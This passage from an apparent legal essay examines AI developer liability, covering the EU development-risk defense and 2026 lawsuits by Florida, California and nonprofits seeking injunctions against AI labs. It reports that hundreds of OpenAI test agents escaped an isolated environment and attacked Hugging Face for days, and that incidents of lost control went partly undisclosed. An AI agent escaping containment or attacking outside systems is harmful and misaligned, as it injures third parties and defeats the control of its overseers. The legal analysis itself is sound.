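This is a stricter test than custom. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the European Court of Justice explained that the defense depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the industry usually does. A developer that ignored outside researchers' warnings could therefore lose the defense under the directive, even if every other developer had ignored them too, whereas it might win under the Bolam test.

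But the defense protects developers from liability for dangers that nobody yet knows how to detect, which may include the worst ones. Weil's version of strict liability would make developers liable for those too. Countries can remove the defense within limits, and Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old directive. Under the new directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injuries and for damage to private property or data. Hospitals could not use it to recover their losses if criminals shut down their network. It also does not cover injuries that a model causes during testing, before its developer has put it on the market or into service.

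### Three lawsuits in 2026

Everything described so far requires someone to be injured first, even if the injury is small. A court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before anyone is injured. In 2026, plaintiffs in Florida and California asked for injunctions against AI developers. They relied partly on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets governments stop conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights everyone shares, such as using a road or breathing clean air.

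Florida sued first. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence and collected children's data without their parents' consent. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Florida originally asked for damages, civil penalties, and orders about children's data and misleading safety claims, but not for control over future models.

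On September 28, after reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state argued OpenAI's leaders had already called for such limits and "asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

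OpenAI had earlier moved the case to federal court because Florida's claims refer to a federal children's privacy law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The judge sent it back to state court in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation.

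California's suit, filed on November 16, concerns the development of models more than their use by the public. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated testing environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls this entirely foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, ignored or missed earlier escapes, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and misled the public about its monitoring.

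California alleges public nuisance and violations of its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. These laws are broad enough to apply to an attack that SB 53 did not cover. The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the danger. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices and pay $2,500 per violation. OpenAI reportedly admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators. If each were one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would be about $400,000. The total could be much higher because California courts can count misleading statements separately, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

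Xinhua adds that, according to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If that is right, it suggests a problem with Weil's plan, because a company that could owe billions of dollars for each near miss would have even more reason to keep quiet about any that outsiders hadn't noticed.

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court for a much broader order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The order would bar these companies from developing or releasing anything more capable than their most advanced systems as of November 12, 2026 (Hetzscholdt, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, 2026). It would also stop AI systems from researching more capable AI on their own. The plaintiffs rely on the Unfair Competition Law and cite both the recent attacks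 and executives' own warnings about catastrophe. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Both California suits are at an early stage.

### "Every major lab"

OpenAI publicly replied that California was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company added that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

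This reply resembles a defense based on custom, but it shows only that OpenAI's rivals know about the same problem. OpenAI would need engineers from those rivals to testify that they too test dangerous models without their usual safeguards, in environments no more secure than OpenAI's, and consider this proper. Without such testimony, the reply may help California, because OpenAI could have foreseen a danger that every lab has identified.

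Even if the rivals did testify, industry custom would not decide the case. California is not bringing a malpractice claim, and in an ordinary negligence case a court could follow *The T.J. Hooper* and find that the whole industry's precautions were inadequate. Custom also would not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public, because a company that promises constant monitoring cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors don't monitor constantly either.

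The reply is more persuasive as an argument about remedies. If all the labs have the problem, an order against one would slow it while its rivals carried on, and a law that covered everyone would be fairer and probably safer. The nonprofits avoid part of this difficulty by suing five companies at once, but the order they seek would still not bind developers elsewhere, including those in China.

### Obstacles to acting first

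The plaintiffs need standing, the right to sue. The attorneys general can establish it with little trouble, because their job includes enforcing these laws for the public. The nonprofits have to show that they lost their own money or property. According to ABC News, they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models.

That argument has a good chance in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. A federal court would be less likely to accept it. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organization cannot acquire standing simply by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

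The harm must also be likely enough to justify a court order. Courts are wary of claims about the end of the world. In 2008, two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They lost, and in 2010 an appeals court held that they lacked standing to sue because their fear of future harm was speculative.

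Courts have been more willing to act when scientists agree that a danger is real but cannot say how large it is. In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), a company had been dumping waste into Lake Superior, and fibers resembling asbestos had reached the drinking water of nearby towns. Nobody could prove that the water had made anyone ill. A federal appeals court refused to close the plant at once, but ordered the company to stop the dumping within a reasonable time. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court shut a chemical waste site before any disaster there, although the state had licensed it. One justice applied the reasoning of the Hand formula before an accident, writing that the more severe the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before a court steps in.

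The California attorney general's case fits these precedents fairly well. Agents have already broken into outside systems, so the state can argue that they will do so again unless OpenAI changes how it tests them. The nonprofits have the same evidence, but they need it to support a prediction about much more capable systems. Hetzscholdt thinks they have good evidence of real control problems and a much weaker case for the freeze. He objects that they equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it, although people use many things, such as drugs, whose effects they cannot completely predict.

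Finally, a judge may doubt that a court should make the decision. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let states use federal nuisance law to limit power companies' carbon emissions, because an expert agency was better equipped than judges to weigh the benefits of electricity against the damage to the climate. State courts are divided about how far nuisance law extends. Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it thought legislators should address the problem. In California, an appeals court held in 2017 that paint companies had to pay to remove lead paint from old houses because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous.

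The ruling in *American Electric Power* depended partly on Congress having given an agency power over carbon emissions. No federal agency has comparable power over frontier AI, so a judge who defers to the experts may be letting the defendants decide.

The difficulty also depends on what the order requires. To enforce the nonprofits' freeze, a judge would have to decide whether a new model was more capable than last year's, even when it was better at mathematics but worse at writing, and weigh the medical and scientific benefits that the freeze would delay. An order to keep test agents off the internet would be much easier to write and check. Florida's request for outside oversight falls between these in difficulty. Courts often appoint independent monitors to check that a company or prison is obeying an order, and a monitor could examine a model before its release. But the judge would first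 have to say what the monitor should look for, and would probably learn that from AI developers.
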